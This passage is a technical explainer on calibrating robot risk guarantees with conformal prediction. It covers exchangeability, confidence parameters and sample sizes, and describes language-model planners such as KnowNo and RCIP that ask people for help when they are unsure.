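# Calibrating robot risk guarantees from sampled environments and human partners

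## What a guarantee from sampled scenarios says

A statistical risk guarantee for a robot is an upper limit on how often the robot will fail in situations it has not met before, together with a level of confidence in that limit. Given a mathematical model of a robot and its surroundings, engineers can sometimes prove that no disturbance within stated bounds leads to a collision. This is mostly impractical for home robots, because no one has a model of all homes and the people who live in them. The statistical method uses a sample instead of a model. Engineers collect dozens or hundreds of situations, test the robot in each, and calculate what the results imply about the next one. Much of the recent work uses conformal prediction, a family of methods that attaches a guaranteed error rate to the output of any predictive model.

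### A robot, a table and a sorting rule

*Risk-Calibrated Human-Robot Interaction via Set-Valued Intent Prediction* (Lidard, Pham and colleagues, 2024) describes a household robot that has to clear a table into three bins for a person who has shown it an example but has not stated a rule. The robot has to work out that one bin is for vegetables, one for children's toys and one for miscellaneous orange things. Some objects clearly belong in one bin, but a carrot could go in two because it is both a vegetable and orange. The robot can guess, perhaps wrongly, or it can ask, which settles the question but takes some of the person's attention.

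What a robot learns from one person may be useless with the next. *TidyBot* (2023) describes a robot that infers each user's sorting rules, because preferences vary too widely for a single plan to suit everybody. *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context* (2025) reports 110,000 examples of tidying from 72 real users, with 93 household objects in 15 environments. It finds their preferences more diverse than those of the artificial, rule-based users in earlier work.

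A *scenario* is one complete episode of this kind, including the table with everything on it, the human partner, and the rule the partner has in mind. In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) define it as a triple of environment, language instruction and goal, where the instruction may be ambiguous and reveals only part of the goal. The *scenario distribution* gives the probability of each combination of table, partner and rule. Nobody can write this distribution down, because that would require knowing, for example, what share of households keep the carrots with the orange toys. Engineers can still sample from it by going to people's tables and recording what they find.

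The robot's *policy* is the rule it uses to choose its actions, including when to ask. A *loss* scores one scenario from 0 to 1. In the simplest version, it is 1 if anything lands in the wrong bin and 0 otherwise. The *risk* is the expected loss over the scenario distribution, which for this simple loss is the probability of failure. Engineers set the policy's thresholds, such as how confident the robot must be before it acts without asking, on a *calibration set* of scenarios that they kept out of training and for which they know the right answer.

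### Independent, identically distributed, exchangeable

Most guarantees of this type assume that the scenarios are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), and either condition can fail while the other holds.

Independence means that no scenario carries information about another. Suppose the engineers recruit their partners from a student house. Flatmates who share a kitchen tend to share a rule for it, so the second flatmate adds little to what the first has shown, and 400 such scenarios contain far less evidence than 400 with strangers. Several scenarios from one person raise the same difficulty. In *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?*, Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues (2024) warn against running trials until enough of them have gone well, a violation that is easier to commit without noticing. Past results then determine the number of trials, and the usual formulas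 no longer apply.

Scenarios are identically distributed when all of them, including those after deployment, come from the same distribution. Vincent and colleagues give an example that violates this condition, a test session that runs into the evening, so that the light changes between trials as the sun sets. The tidying robot would have the same problem if its makers calibrated it in December, on tables covered with wrapping paper, and sold it in February. Even if the December households were unrelated to one another, the sample would not represent the tables the robot has to tidy after it is sold. As a precaution, Vincent and colleagues advise teams to commit in writing to the sampling rule and the number of trials before the first trial.

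Some guarantees need only a weaker condition, that the scenarios are *exchangeable*, meaning their joint distribution is the same in any order. Suppose the engineers shuffle an archive of 401 recorded tables, calibrate on the first 400 and test on the last. These scenarios are exchangeable because the shuffle made every order equally likely. They are not independent, because once the archive's contents are known, the first 400 tables determine the last. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, a textbook by Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), gives sampling without replacement as a standard example of exchangeability; i.i.d. draws are another.

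A short argument about ranks shows why exchangeability is enough for a guarantee. If all 401 tables are ranked by how badly the robot's predictor does on each, with no ties, the new table is equally likely to hold any rank. It is therefore among the 60 hardest with probability 60/401, just under 15%. The 400 calibration scores are enough to set a threshold that handles every table up to rank 341, so the robot fails on the new table with probability below 15%.

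The argument holds whatever the shape of the scenario distribution, which may be skewed, have several peaks or include many unusual households. It also holds for a poor predictor, because its scores can still be ranked. Angelopoulos and colleagues note that a poor fit makes the *prediction set*, the list of actions or intents that the robot still considers plausible, large and possibly infinite. A robot that asks whenever more than one option remains will therefore ask more questions with a poor predictor, but the error limit will still hold.

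Besides the short list of statistical assumptions, these guarantees depend on assumptions about the robot and the person. Ren and colleagues assume that the human answers truthfully and that low-level control can carry out the chosen action. *Safe Planning in Unknown Environments Using Conformalized Semantic Maps* (Sundarsingh, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a navigation planner that needs no model of its sensors or their noise, only i.i.d. sample environments from an unknown distribution. Its guarantee does not cover the case in which a sensor gets no reading from an object, so that the map shows free space where the object stands. A buyer of the tidying robot would want to read the definition of the loss as closely as the percentage. If the loss counts only wrong choices of bin, the risk does not include a glass that slips from the gripper on its way to the right bin.

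### Alpha, delta and the luck of the calibration set

These guarantees involve two probabilities. The risk limit, *alpha*, is the highest average failure rate the user accepts in new scenarios. An alpha of 15% allows at most 15 failures per 100 new scenarios on average. *Delta* is the probability of drawing a calibration set so unrepresentative that the guarantee is false. For example, the engineers may happen to draw 400 partners with unusually obvious rules. The thresholds would then be too lax, and the true risk would exceed alpha even though nobody made a mistake. If a thousand teams each calibrated a robot on fresh scenarios with delta at 0.01, up to about ten would have robots that fail more often than promised, and those teams could not tell from their own calibration data.

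The rank argument above gives a *marginal guarantee*, which involves no delta and averages over both the new scenario and the calibration set. Ren and colleagues point out that relying on that probability for every new scenario would require a fresh calibration set each time. This is impractical in a household, where the owner has one robot with one calibration and wants to know that robot's risk. A *calibration-conditional guarantee* bounds that risk: with probability at least 1 − delta over the draw of the calibration set, the resulting robot's risk is at most alpha.

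The coverage of a given calibration set is the probability that the prediction set it produces contains the right answer. For i.i.d. scenarios and scores without ties, this coverage follows a Beta distribution, a bell-like curve between 0 and 1. Angelopoulos and colleagues give its mean as 1 − alpha and its variance as alpha(1 − alpha)/(n + 2) for n calibration scenarios. With 400 scenarios and an alpha of 15%, the standard deviation is about 1.8 percentage points. A little under half of all calibration sets then yield a robot whose true error rate is above 15%, and about one in a hundred yields an error rate of 19% or more. The marginal guarantee still holds. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) describes it as controlling only the mean of this distribution, while the lower tail determines how often a bad calibration set occurs.

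The remedy is to calibrate to a stricter limit than the one promised. To keep the error rate under 15% with delta at 0.01, engineers with 400 scenarios have to calibrate as if the limit were about 11%. Ren and colleagues make a similar adjustment with the same number of scenarios and the same delta. As a result, the robot asks for help more often than a 15% target seems to require.

The stronger guarantee also needs the stronger assumption. In the shuffled archive, once the 400 calibration tables are known, the last table is known too, so the robot's conditional error rate is either 0 or 1. It is 1 in nearly 15% of shuffles, so the stronger guarantee cannot hold for any delta below that share. The marginal guarantee still holds because it averages over shuffles. A guarantee about one particular calibration set requires the distribution of scores in the sample to settle near the population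 distribution as the sample grows, and Angelopoulos and colleagues explain that exchangeability alone does not ensure this.

### How many scenarios a risk limit costs

The number of scenarios behind a guarantee follows from elementary probability once the policy is fixed and the loss is 0 or 1. Suppose the robot gets through n independent scenarios without a failure. If its true risk were alpha, the probability of such a clean run would be (1 − alpha)^n. The engineers can rule out a risk of alpha or more, with delta as the chance of being wrong, when this probability is no larger than delta. Solving for n gives

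n ≥ ln(delta) / ln(1 − alpha),

rounded up to a whole number. The table uses delta = 0.01. Its last column assumes the pace at which Lidard and colleagues collected calibration data on a physical robot, about 8 hours for 400 scenarios.

| Risk limit (alpha) | Scenarios needed, with no failure | Hours of data collection |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 29 | 0.6 |
| 1% | 459 | 9 |
| 0.1% | 4,603 | 92 |
| 0.01% | 46,050 | 921 |

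For small limits, the required number of scenarios is about 4.6 divided by alpha, so reducing the limit tenfold requires about ten times as many scenarios. Reducing delta tenfold, from 0.01 to 0.001, raises the requirement at a 1% limit only from 459 scenarios to 688.

Real robots sometimes fail, and each failure increases the number of scenarios needed. For a 1% limit, one failure raises it from 459 to 662. The engineers calculate how likely a robot with a true risk of exactly alpha would be to fail so few times by chance. This is the exact binomial test, and the corresponding confidence bound is called the Clopper-Pearson bound. With 400 scenarios and a limit of 15%, a robot right at the limit would fail 60 times on average. It would fail 43 times or fewer with a probability of about 0.8%, and 44 times or fewer with a probability of about 1.3%. So at delta = 0.01, the engineers can certify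 the 15% limit only if the robot fails in at most 43 of the 400 scenarios, an observed rate of 10.75%. This is the same margin as in the previous section, where a promise of 15% required a calibration target of about 11%, because the two calculations are equivalent.

At this delta, a set of 400 scenarios cannot certify a 1% risk limit, even if the robot never fails. A robot with a true risk of 1% has a 1.8% chance of getting through all 400 without a failure, which is more than delta allows. The lowest limit that 400 scenarios without a failure can certify is about 1.15%.

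Many robot experiments are far smaller than this. Vincent and colleagues observe that papers on learned policies commonly report fewer than 50 trials. Fifty trials without a failure would support an upper limit of 8.8% on the failure rate at delta = 0.01. In one of their own tests, a robot poured ice from a cup and succeeded in 38 of 50 trials, or 76%. Using a bound slightly tighter than Clopper and Pearson's, they could claim with 95% confidence a success rate of at least 64.1%.

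All these numbers hold for a policy fixed before anyone looked at the scenarios. If engineers try many settings on the same data and keep the one that did best, they need to correct for the number of tests.

Guarding against rare and severe harms takes many scenarios. Suppose the tidying robot drops broken glass into the toy bin in one scenario out of a thousand. About two in three calibration sets of 400 scenarios would contain no such case, so the harm would not affect the thresholds. Certifying that the rate is below 0.1% takes 4,603 scenarios without an accident, or more than two working weeks at the pace above. Even 0.1% is not a low rate for an appliance in daily use. Ten thousand such robots, each tidying one table an evening, could cause ten accidents every evening without breaching the limit. Simulation makes it practical to run large numbers of scenarios, but the guarantee then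 covers the simulator's scenario distribution and applies to real homes only to the extent that the simulator resembles them.

A graded loss does not solve this problem, because the risk adds mild and severe failures together. If a misplaced toy has a loss of 0.05 and broken glass in the toy bin has a loss of 1, a risk of 0.01 can mean one misplaced toy in every five scenarios or broken glass in one of every hundred. Severe harm needs its own loss and limit, which require their own, much larger sample. Where nobody can collect that sample, the robot needs another safeguard, such as a hard rule that it never picks up glass.

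### An average over partners

A risk limit of 15% applies to the average over the whole scenario distribution, which includes all partners, and not to each partner separately. Suppose nine partners in ten sort by kind of object and the tenth sorts by colour. The robot fails in 6% of scenarios with the first group and in 96% with the tenth partner. The overall risk is 0.9 × 6% + 0.1 × 96% = 15%, so the guarantee holds. It would also hold if the robot failed in 15% of scenarios with every partner, and the overall risk alone does not distinguish the two cases.

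A guarantee over new scenarios assumes that each one brings a newly drawn partner, but a household keeps the same people, so the average doesn't describe what the tenth partner experiences. Over thirty evenings, someone in the large group can expect about two failures, while the tenth partner, who sorts by colour, can expect about twenty-nine. Calibration-conditional guarantees don't help, because they account for chance variation in the calibration draw, which isn't what causes the tenth partner's failures. A larger calibration set would confirm the 15% more precisely but wouldn't change how the robot behaves.

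If the engineers can tell the groups apart beforehand, they can calibrate each one separately. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the marginal guarantee holds within each of a finite number of groups if each group has its own threshold, computed only from that group's scenarios. But this leaves less data for each threshold. Of 400 scenarios, about 40 would come from the colour-sorters, and the engineers could certify a 15% limit at delta = 0.01 from those 40 only if none of them failed. A group missing from the calibration set gets an infinite threshold, so the robot treats every option as plausible and always asks. The robot also can't use people's sorting rules to choose a threshold, because those rules are what it is trying to find out. It would have to use something visible from the start, such as the type of household, which may not correlate with the rule.

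Angelopoulos and colleagues show that no useful guarantee can hold for every individual partner, rather than for groups of partners, when partners and tables vary continuously and nothing further is assumed about the distribution. Any particular combination of partner and table has essentially no chance of appearing in the calibration set, so the data can never rule out that the robot fails with that combination. A method that guaranteed 85% coverage for each combination would have to include every possible answer in its prediction set at least 85% of the time. The tidying robot would then ask where nearly every object goes, including objects whose place is obvious.

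## A language-model planner that asks when unsure

KnowNo, which Ren and colleagues built at Princeton University and Google DeepMind, is a planner for robots that take instructions in ordinary language. A large language model proposes the robot's next step, and conformal prediction determines whether the robot takes that step or asks a person first. In one example, a person tells a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave while a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are on the counter. The scenario consists of the counter with the two bowls, the instruction, and the person's unstated goal of microwaving the plastic bowl. Ren and colleagues assume nothing about the distribution of scenarios except that they can draw independent samples from it.

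### From an instruction to a question

A language model assigns a probability to any sentence, so the probability of the sentence that describes a plan looks like a natural measure of confidence in the plan. It is a poor one. The probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its parts, and long sentences therefore tend to score lower than short ones whatever they mean. KnowNo avoids the problem by turning planning into a multiple-choice test:

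1. The language model reads a text description of the scene, the instruction and a few worked examples from other scenes, and writes four candidate steps that differ in meaning.
2. The software adds a fifth candidate, "an option not listed here", shuffles the list and labels the options A to E.
3. The model reads the list and has to name the correct option with a single letter. The probabilities it gives to the five letters serve as its confidence in the five options.
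4. The robot keeps every option whose confidence reaches a threshold fixed during calibration. These options form the prediction set.
5. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it shows the person the remaining options. The person picks the right one, or stops the robot if the right one is missing. If the right one is "an option not listed here", the person tells the robot what to do.

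The multiple-choice format matters a good deal in practice. In a simulated task with vague quantities, such as "a few blocks", KnowNo asked for help in 79% of scenarios and kept 2.17 options on average. When Ren and colleagues calibrated on sentence probabilities instead, the robot asked for help in every scenario and kept 4.06 options on average.

To set the threshold, the engineers collect calibration scenarios and label the correct option in each. Every scenario then gets a score,

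s = 1 − (the model's confidence in the correct option).

A score near 0 means that the model gave the right answer high confidence, and a score near 1 means that it gave the right answer almost none. The engineers sort the scores and choose one of the higher ones as the cut-off, q. In a new scenario, the robot keeps an option if 1 minus the model's confidence in it is at most q. Suppose q is 0.80, so an option needs a confidence of at least 0.20. If the model gives 0.55 to the plastic bowl, 0.30 to the metal bowl and 0.15 to everything else, the robot asks which of the two bowls the person means. If the model gives 0.90 to the plastic bowl, the robot goes ahead.

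If the model is often confident and wrong, the calibration scores are high, which raises q and makes the planner ask more questions.

### The threshold and its proof

With n calibration scenarios and a risk limit alpha, the cut-off q is the k-th smallest score, where

k = (n + 1)(1 − alpha), rounded up to a whole number.

The proof that this is enough is the rank argument from the previous section, applied to these scores. Write s₁ to sₙ for the calibration scores and sₙ₊₁ for the score of the correct option in the new scenario, which the robot cannot compute because it does not know which option is correct. The prediction set contains the correct option exactly when sₙ₊₁ is at most q. Suppose that no two scores are equal. If sₙ₊₁ is above q, at least k calibration scores lie below it, so it ranks k + 1 or higher among all n + 1 scores. If it is below q, at most k − 1 calibration scores lie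 below it, and it ranks k or lower. The set therefore contains the correct option exactly when the new score has one of the k lowest ranks. Exchangeability makes every rank equally likely, so

P(the set contains the correct option) = k / (n + 1) ≥ 1 − alpha.

Ties can only raise this probability, as Feliren, Asyhari and Saputra (2026) show in *ENCP*, a paper on robots that follow route instructions. The proof requires the scoring rule to be fixed before calibration starts. If an engineer rewrites the prompt after seeing the calibration scores and then reuses the same scenarios, the guarantee no longer holds.

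A coverage guarantee is also a guarantee of task success if the person answers correctly and the robot can carry out the option it chooses. When the set contains the correct option, the robot either has only that option or asks the person, who identifies it. The robot therefore fails only when the set omits the correct option.

For 400 scenarios and a limit of 15%, (n + 1)(1 − alpha) is 340.85, which rounds up to 341, so the cut-off is the 341st smallest score, as in the example of the 401 tables.

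KnowNo is designed to meet the calibration-conditional promise with delta at 0.01, which requires the stricter calibration limit of about 11%. The exact figure comes from the Beta distribution of coverage, whose parameters for a calibration limit a are n + 1 − v and v, where v is (n + 1)a rounded down. The engineers need the largest v for which coverage has at most a 1% chance of falling below 85%. This is v = 44, so the limit is 44/401, or 10.97%. The cut-off moves from the 341st smallest score to the 357th, and average coverage rises from 85% to 89%. For a promise of 25%, the same formula gives a calibration limit of about 20%.

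### Calibrating on whole episodes

The proof so far covers a robot that plans once. A robot that sorts three objects has to plan three times, and what it sees at the second step depends on what it did at the first. Four hundred such episodes contain 1,200 decisions, but these are not 1,200 independent calibration scores, because the three decisions in an episode share a table, a person and a history. They are not identically distributed either, because the robot's actions change the situations it meets later. Feliren and colleagues add that even when whole episodes are exchangeable, the pooled steps generally are not, partly because episodes differ in length.

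Even correct coverage at each step would not guarantee the same coverage over a whole episode. If each of three steps had 85% coverage and the misses were independent, the sets would contain the right option at all three steps in only 61% of episodes.

Pooling can also stop the robot from asking at all. In the tests by Feliren and colleagues, two of the three scoring rules give a score of 0 whenever the navigation policy's top-ranked action is the right one, as it is on most steps of a route. With a risk limit of 30%, the cut-off computed from pooled steps fell so low that, for two of the four policies, those rules kept only the top-ranked action. The many easy steps had outweighed the few hard ones, such as the choice between two doors, where a question would have helped.

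One remedy is to divide the risk limit among the steps, for example 5% for each of three. This is valid but usually too cautious, and the engineers have to know the number of steps in advance. KnowNo instead gives each episode a single score based on its worst moment:

episode score = 1 − (the lowest confidence in the correct option at any step).

If the model's confidence in the correct option is 0.90, 0.35 and 0.80 at the three steps, the episode's score is 0.65, one minus the lowest of the three. Each scenario now has one score, however many decisions it contains. Independent scenarios have independent scores, so the rank proof applies unchanged with n = 400.

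The cut-off applies to whole episodes, but the robot has to act at each step before it has seen the later ones. Ren and colleagues show that the guarantee still holds if the robot builds a prediction set at each step with the same q. A sequence of options, one for each step, belongs to the episode-level prediction set if its lowest confidence is at least 1 − q. That happens exactly when every option in the sequence has a confidence of at least 1 − q, and so belongs to the set the robot builds at that step. The step-by-step sets therefore allow the same sequences as the episode-level set, and the correct sequence is among them with probability at least 1 − alpha.

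The calibration episodes all follow the correct path, because the labelled data record what the robot sees after doing the right thing at every earlier step. A deployed robot can make a mistake and end up in a situation that no calibration episode contains. The proof still holds, because the robot takes the correct option, alone or with help, as long as each set contains it. The robot can leave the correct path only at a step where the set omits the correct option, and the proof has already counted that episode as a failure. The guarantee does not cover how much damage the robot does after a first mistake.

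Some tasks have several acceptable answers, as when a person asks for a soda and would be happy with either the Coke or the Sprite. For these tasks, Ren and colleagues calibrate on the acceptable option in which the model has the most confidence. In a task with several steps, this oddly requires the person to choose the acceptable option that the model ranks highest. If the person picks a lower-ranked one, the robot follows a sequence of steps that the proof doesn't cover.

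*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that exchangeability is less plausible in sequential settings. Episode-level calibration assumes that whole scenarios are exchangeable, rather than steps. This is easier to defend, and there is evidence that the method then works as the theory predicts. Feliren and colleagues used a worst-step score of the same kind, adjusted for the policy's confidence at each step, and randomly split one pool of routes into calibration and test episodes 300 times. Average coverage of whole routes stayed within 0.2 percentage points of the target. Coverage was lower when the test buildings were absent from the calibration data, a case where they do not assume that episodes are exchangeable.

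### Trials in simulation and on hardware

Ren and colleagues ran most of their tests with PaLM-2L, a 2023 Google language model. They mainly compared their method with a simpler rule, Simple Set, which uses the model's confidences without adjusting them. It adds options from most to least confident until their total confidence reaches the desired success rate.

In simulation, a robot arm moved coloured blocks and bowls on a table. Each instruction was ambiguous about an object's name ("receptacle" for bowl), a quantity, or a direction ("next to"). Over 200 trials for each method and setting, with a risk limit of 15%, KnowNo's success rate stayed closest to the target overall. It asked for help more often when the instructions were harder, with a help rate of 18% for unusual names, 69% for vague directions and 79% for vague quantities. At some success levels, it asked for help up to 24% less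 than Simple Set. Asking the language model directly whether it was certain also worked well at some success levels, but that method doesn't let the user choose the error rate.

Two experiments on physical robots tested the whole system. In the first, an arm sorted three toy foods onto two plates according to a person's tastes, with 50 trials for each of the two methods that ask for help. In the second, a mobile robot in an office kitchen fetched, stored or threw away objects. To compare help rates fairly, Ren and colleagues tuned Simple Set to make as many correct plans as KnowNo.

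| Experiment and method | Target | Correct plan | Task completed | Scenarios with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food sorting, KnowNo | 75% | 76% | 74% | 92% |
| Food sorting, Simple Set | tuned to match | 76% | 72% | 100% |
| Food sorting, no help | none | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen, KnowNo | 85% | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| Kitchen, Simple Set | tuned to match | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| Kitchen, no help | none | 62% | 51% | 0% |

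The robot sorting three pieces of toy food asked for help at 58% of its steps with KnowNo and 72% with Simple Set. With KnowNo, it asked at least once in 92% of trials and still failed in about one in four, as the 25% risk limit allows. That is a lot of help for a small task, but without help the robot finished only 38% of its tasks.

Fifty hardware trials are too few to confirm the promised 75% success rate. If 37 of 50 succeed, a 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from roughly 60% to 85%. Support for the 75% rate comes from the proof and the larger simulated tests, while the hardware trials mainly show that the system runs on a real arm.

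In a third hardware setting, two arms with limited reach shared a table, and every instruction left something out, such as which side of the table the person was on. KnowNo asked in 92% of scenarios and planned correctly in 84%, against a target of 85%. In ten physical trials, the robot asked nine times and succeeded nine times.

Ren and colleagues also replaced PaLM-2L with GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model. GPT-3.5 was biased toward options D and E over A and B, which distorted its confidence scores. The planner still made correct plans in 87% of kitchen scenarios, but it asked for help in 86% of them, compared with 67% when using PaLM-2L.

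### Scenarios from a random number generator

Labelling 400 scenarios took about 1.5 hours for tasks with one decision and about 4 hours for tasks with several.

Ren and colleagues wrote the scenario distributions themselves rather than collecting scenarios from real kitchens. For the simulated table, they listed the possible goals and the ambiguous ways of phrasing each, and a short program picked among them with equal probability. For the office kitchen, they defined seven equally weighted types of instruction. Pronoun puzzles are one type, so they make up a seventh of the instructions, a larger share than in most real offices. In one such puzzle, the robot hears that there is an apple and a bottle of water on the counter and that "it" is rotten, and is told to throw "it" away.

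The same program drew the calibration and test scenarios in these experiments, so they were independent and identically distributed by construction. The experiments are therefore a good check of the mathematics and software, but they give no evidence that scenarios from real homes would meet the same conditions or that the help rates would be similar there. Ren and colleagues suggest that a robot could later collect its calibration data from end users, for example in their homes.

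The person in the sorting experiment was simulated too. This person liked 14 foods, such as carrots and eggs, and disliked 14 others, such as donuts and Skittles. The prompt gave the language model ten of these 28 preferences. The list was the same in every scenario, so only the food on the table varied, and the 75% is an average over meals for one partner. The tidying robot of the previous section would also need a sample of partners, because it has to work for households with different rules.

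### What the person and the hardware have to get right

The proof assumes that the person gives faithful help, so any human error adds to the risk. If the person chooses or approves a wrong option in 5% of scenarios, a robot with a 15% risk limit may fail in as many as 20%. The robot asks most often when the instruction is ambiguous and several options look alike, which is also when a distracted person is likely to make a mistake. Ren and colleagues leave human error to future work.

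The language model plans from a text description of the scene, so perception has to be correct. If the object detector mistakes a metal bowl for a plastic one, the robot may act on the wrong bowl even when the model chooses the right sentence. In the sorting experiment, the detector often confused dark toys such as the peanut butter and the meat patty. Ren and colleagues responded by changing the scenario distribution so that such items did not appear together. This is legitimate because a guarantee holds for whatever distribution the engineers sample, but the resulting guarantee doesn't cover a table that holds both.

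The third assumption, that the robot can carry out the action it has chosen, did not hold in the kitchen. The planner produced correct plans 87% of the time, above its 85% target, but the robot's low-level actions succeeded only about 86% of the time. Multiplying the two rates gives 75%, close to the 76% of tasks that the robot completed. A user who had set the risk limit at 15% would have seen a failure rate of 24%. In the sorting experiment, the arm's pick-and-place routine failed only once in 50 trials. It helped that the team had stuck clear tape on the donut, the waffle and some other toys so that the suction gripper could hold them.

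Even when these assumptions hold, the success rate is an average over scenarios in which the robot asks for help and scenarios in which it acts alone. The robot acts alone when its set contains a single option. Such a set is less likely to include the right option than a set with several, so the errors are concentrated there. In *Introspective Planning*, Liang, Zhang and Fernández Fisac (2024) reran KnowNo with GPT-4 Turbo on 200 household tasks. It reached a success rate of 84.5% against a target of 85%, but when it acted without asking, it was wrong 35.3% of the time. Someone who takes the 85% as the robot's reliability when it acts without asking will therefore trust it too much.

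### Successors and their help rates

Language models have improved greatly since 2023, so KnowNo's original scores are now only of historical interest. The guarantee holds regardless of the model, but how often the robot asks for help depends on it, and most of the work on KnowNo's successors has tried to reduce these requests.

Liang and colleagues traced many of KnowNo's questions to poor reasoning about whether an instruction was ambiguous. When they re-ran KnowNo, it asked for help in 51.3% of tasks with unambiguous instructions. It also tended to ask poor questions. If a person wants a soda and the robot offers a Coke, a Sprite and an apple, the episode counts as a success under the usual statistics, even though an apple is not a soda.

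Their method adds a step of written reasoning before the multiple-choice test. People first mark the valid options in a set of example tasks, and the language model explains in writing why they are valid. For each new instruction, the software retrieves the three most similar examples, and the model uses them to reason about the new case before it states its confidences. Calibration then proceeds as in KnowNo, with 400 scenarios and delta at 0.01. On the same 200 tasks, the help rate fell from 77.5% to 63.0%, and the share of unambiguous tasks in which the robot asked a needless question fell from 51.3% to 6.4%. The success rate was 87.5%. When the robot acted without asking, it was wrong 21.6% of the time, better than 35.3% but still far above 15%.

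The improvement requires extra labeled tasks. Liang and colleagues used 400 in addition to the 400 for calibration, although they report satisfactory results with about 100. They also found that the same reasoning did better without conformal prediction. When the model listed the options it considered valid, it succeeded in 96.5% of tasks with a help rate of 67.5%. Part of this gap is expected, because the conformal version's threshold was calibrated for 85% success. But the uncalibrated version also asked no unnecessary questions. Its user has only the test results to go on, though, with no guarantee for new tasks.

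In *CoFineLLM*, Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025) fine-tuned Gemma3-1B, a small open language model, so that its confidences would produce smaller prediction sets. The usual training objective rewards the model for giving a high probability to the correct action. CoFineLLM adds a penalty that applies when the prediction set contains the correct action but a wrong action has also cleared the threshold. The penalty grows as the highest-confidence wrong action rises further above the threshold. It stays close to zero while the correct action is missing from the set, so the model first learns to include the correct action and then to exclude wrong ones. Because training changes the confidences, the software recomputes the threshold from a calibration set at regular intervals.

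The planner was tested in a simulated grid world with keys, balls, boxes and doors, where it chose among six simple actions such as turning left or picking something up. Wang and colleagues drew 4,000 scenarios for training, 400 for calibration and 400 for evaluation. With a coverage target of 95%, the original model kept all six actions at every step, so it always asked for help. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced the help rate to 12.7% of steps, and the added penalty reduced it to 9.7%. The share of missions the robot finished without asking for help rose from 41.2% to 49.8%.

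Most of that drop, from 100% to 12.7%, came from ordinary training on the task. The penalty helps least when the user wants the most safety. It cut the help rate from 3.7% to 1.0% of steps at a target of 85%, but only from 14.4% to 13.3% at 96%. At the 85% target the planner got 97% of missions right, so the small model had become accurate enough in its grid world to need little of the threshold's protection. These help rates are not directly comparable with KnowNo's 58% of steps in the sorting experiment, because the robot there had to find out a person's tastes, while the grid-world missions stated what the person wanted.

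CoFineLLM still needs independent scenarios from the deployment distribution and a person who picks the correct action whenever it is on the list. It also requires more care in keeping data separate. Feliren and colleagues, who train part of a scoring rule in one version of their method, point out that using the same scenarios for fitting and calibration breaks the proof. Engineers who fine-tune the planner therefore need to set the final threshold on scenarios not used in training. Wang and colleagues also tested CoFineLLM, without recalibrating, on 80 scenarios from a different grid world with traffic cones, fire hydrants and cars. The help rate was 6.0% and coverage was 98.1%. These results are encouraging, but no theorem guarantees coverage in this setting, and the missions were of the same four types as before.

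*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) relaxes the assumption that had failed in KnowNo's kitchen, that the robot will execute its plan successfully. The robot chooses among predicted outcomes of its own actions rather than verbal plans that its arm may be unable to carry out. It draws ten samples from its low-level control policy, and a learned model of the world predicts what each would lead to. A vision-language model, which can interpret video as well as text, describes these outcomes in words, and the descriptions become the options in a multiple-choice test, with "none of the above" added as the last option. If only "none of the above" remains in the prediction set, the robot concludes that it lacks the skill and asks a person to take over the controls and demonstrate. If several options remain, it asks what the person meant.

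Calibration again uses the worst step of each episode, but with a stricter score. KnowNo requires the set to contain at least one acceptable option, while Yuan and colleagues require it to contain all of them, so that the robot does not guess between outcomes the person might distinguish. They tested the method in simulation and on a robot arm that put a cup into one of two bins or a block into one of two holes. Clarifying questions raised the success rate for ambiguous instructions by 15 percentage points over an uncalibrated version. In the cup task, people had to intervene in 6% of steps, counting each question as one step. The figure was 10% when a person watched and decided when to intervene, and 16% when the robot called for help because several copies of its policy disagreed.

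The statistical basis is weaker than KnowNo's. Yuan and colleagues calibrated on 80 scenarios with a target of 85% coverage and tested on 40. Their theorem gives a marginal guarantee, which holds on average over calibration sets. With 80 scenarios, coverage varies between calibration sets with a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points. About one set in a hundred would give coverage below 75%, and 40 test scenarios are too few to detect this reliably. To guarantee 85% at delta = 0.01 with so few scenarios, they would have had to calibrate for an error rate of about 6% instead of 15%, and the planner would probably have asked many more questions.

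The guarantee now assumes that the descriptions match what the actions would do, rather than that every chosen action succeeds. If the world model predicts that the block will slide into the hole but it jams, the robot proceeds with confidence and fails. Learning from a person's demonstrations also changes the robot's policy, so the old calibration no longer applies. Yuan and colleagues recalibrate after learning, but a household would have to supply newly labelled scenarios each time its robot improved.

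## Limiting both errors and questions when human intent is unknown

A KnowNo user sets only a risk limit for errors. The guarantee does not cover how often the robot asks for help, which depends on the task and the language model. In the food-sorting experiment, the robot asked in 92% of scenarios. Lidard and colleagues, also at Princeton University, designed Risk-Calibrated Interactive Planning (RCIP) to let the user limit both errors and questions. In one of their examples, a person accepts a failure rate of 20% and is willing to help in at most 10% of scenarios.

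RCIP also gives the human partner a larger role in its definition of a scenario. A scenario consists of an environment, a particular person whose intent may change at random during the episode, and the task's goal and constraints. As with KnowNo, engineers need only independent samples of these scenarios.

### From intents to actions

The engineers begin with a finite list of intents a person might have. For each intent, a planner works out the robot's best action, and a separate predictor assigns the intent a confidence between 0 and 1. Several intents can call for the same action, so RCIP adds up the confidences of the intents that share an action.

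Suppose the tidying robot is holding a carrot. The predictor gives 0.30 to the intent "sort by vegetables", 0.25 to "sort by fresh produce" and 0.45 to "sort by the colour orange". The vegetables and the produce go in the same bin, so that bin gets 0.55 and the orange bin gets 0.45. The robot keeps every action whose total reaches a threshold, lambda, and then does one of three things:

- If one action remains, the robot carries it out.
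- If several remain, it asks the person for their intent and takes the action that fits the answer.
- If none remains, it stops, and the episode counts as a failure.

With lambda at 0.50, the robot puts the carrot with the vegetables. At 0.40 it asks, and at 0.60 it stops. If the carrot were green, the colour intent would be eliminated, and the robot would not need to ask whether the person meant vegetables or produce.

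Lidard and colleagues define this rule in two ways that can lead to different actions. In the definition for a single decision, an action counts only if at least one intent behind it reaches the threshold by itself. At a threshold of 0.40, only the orange intent reaches it, so the robot would put the carrot in the orange bin without asking. In the definition for tasks with several steps, only the total matters, so the robot would ask.

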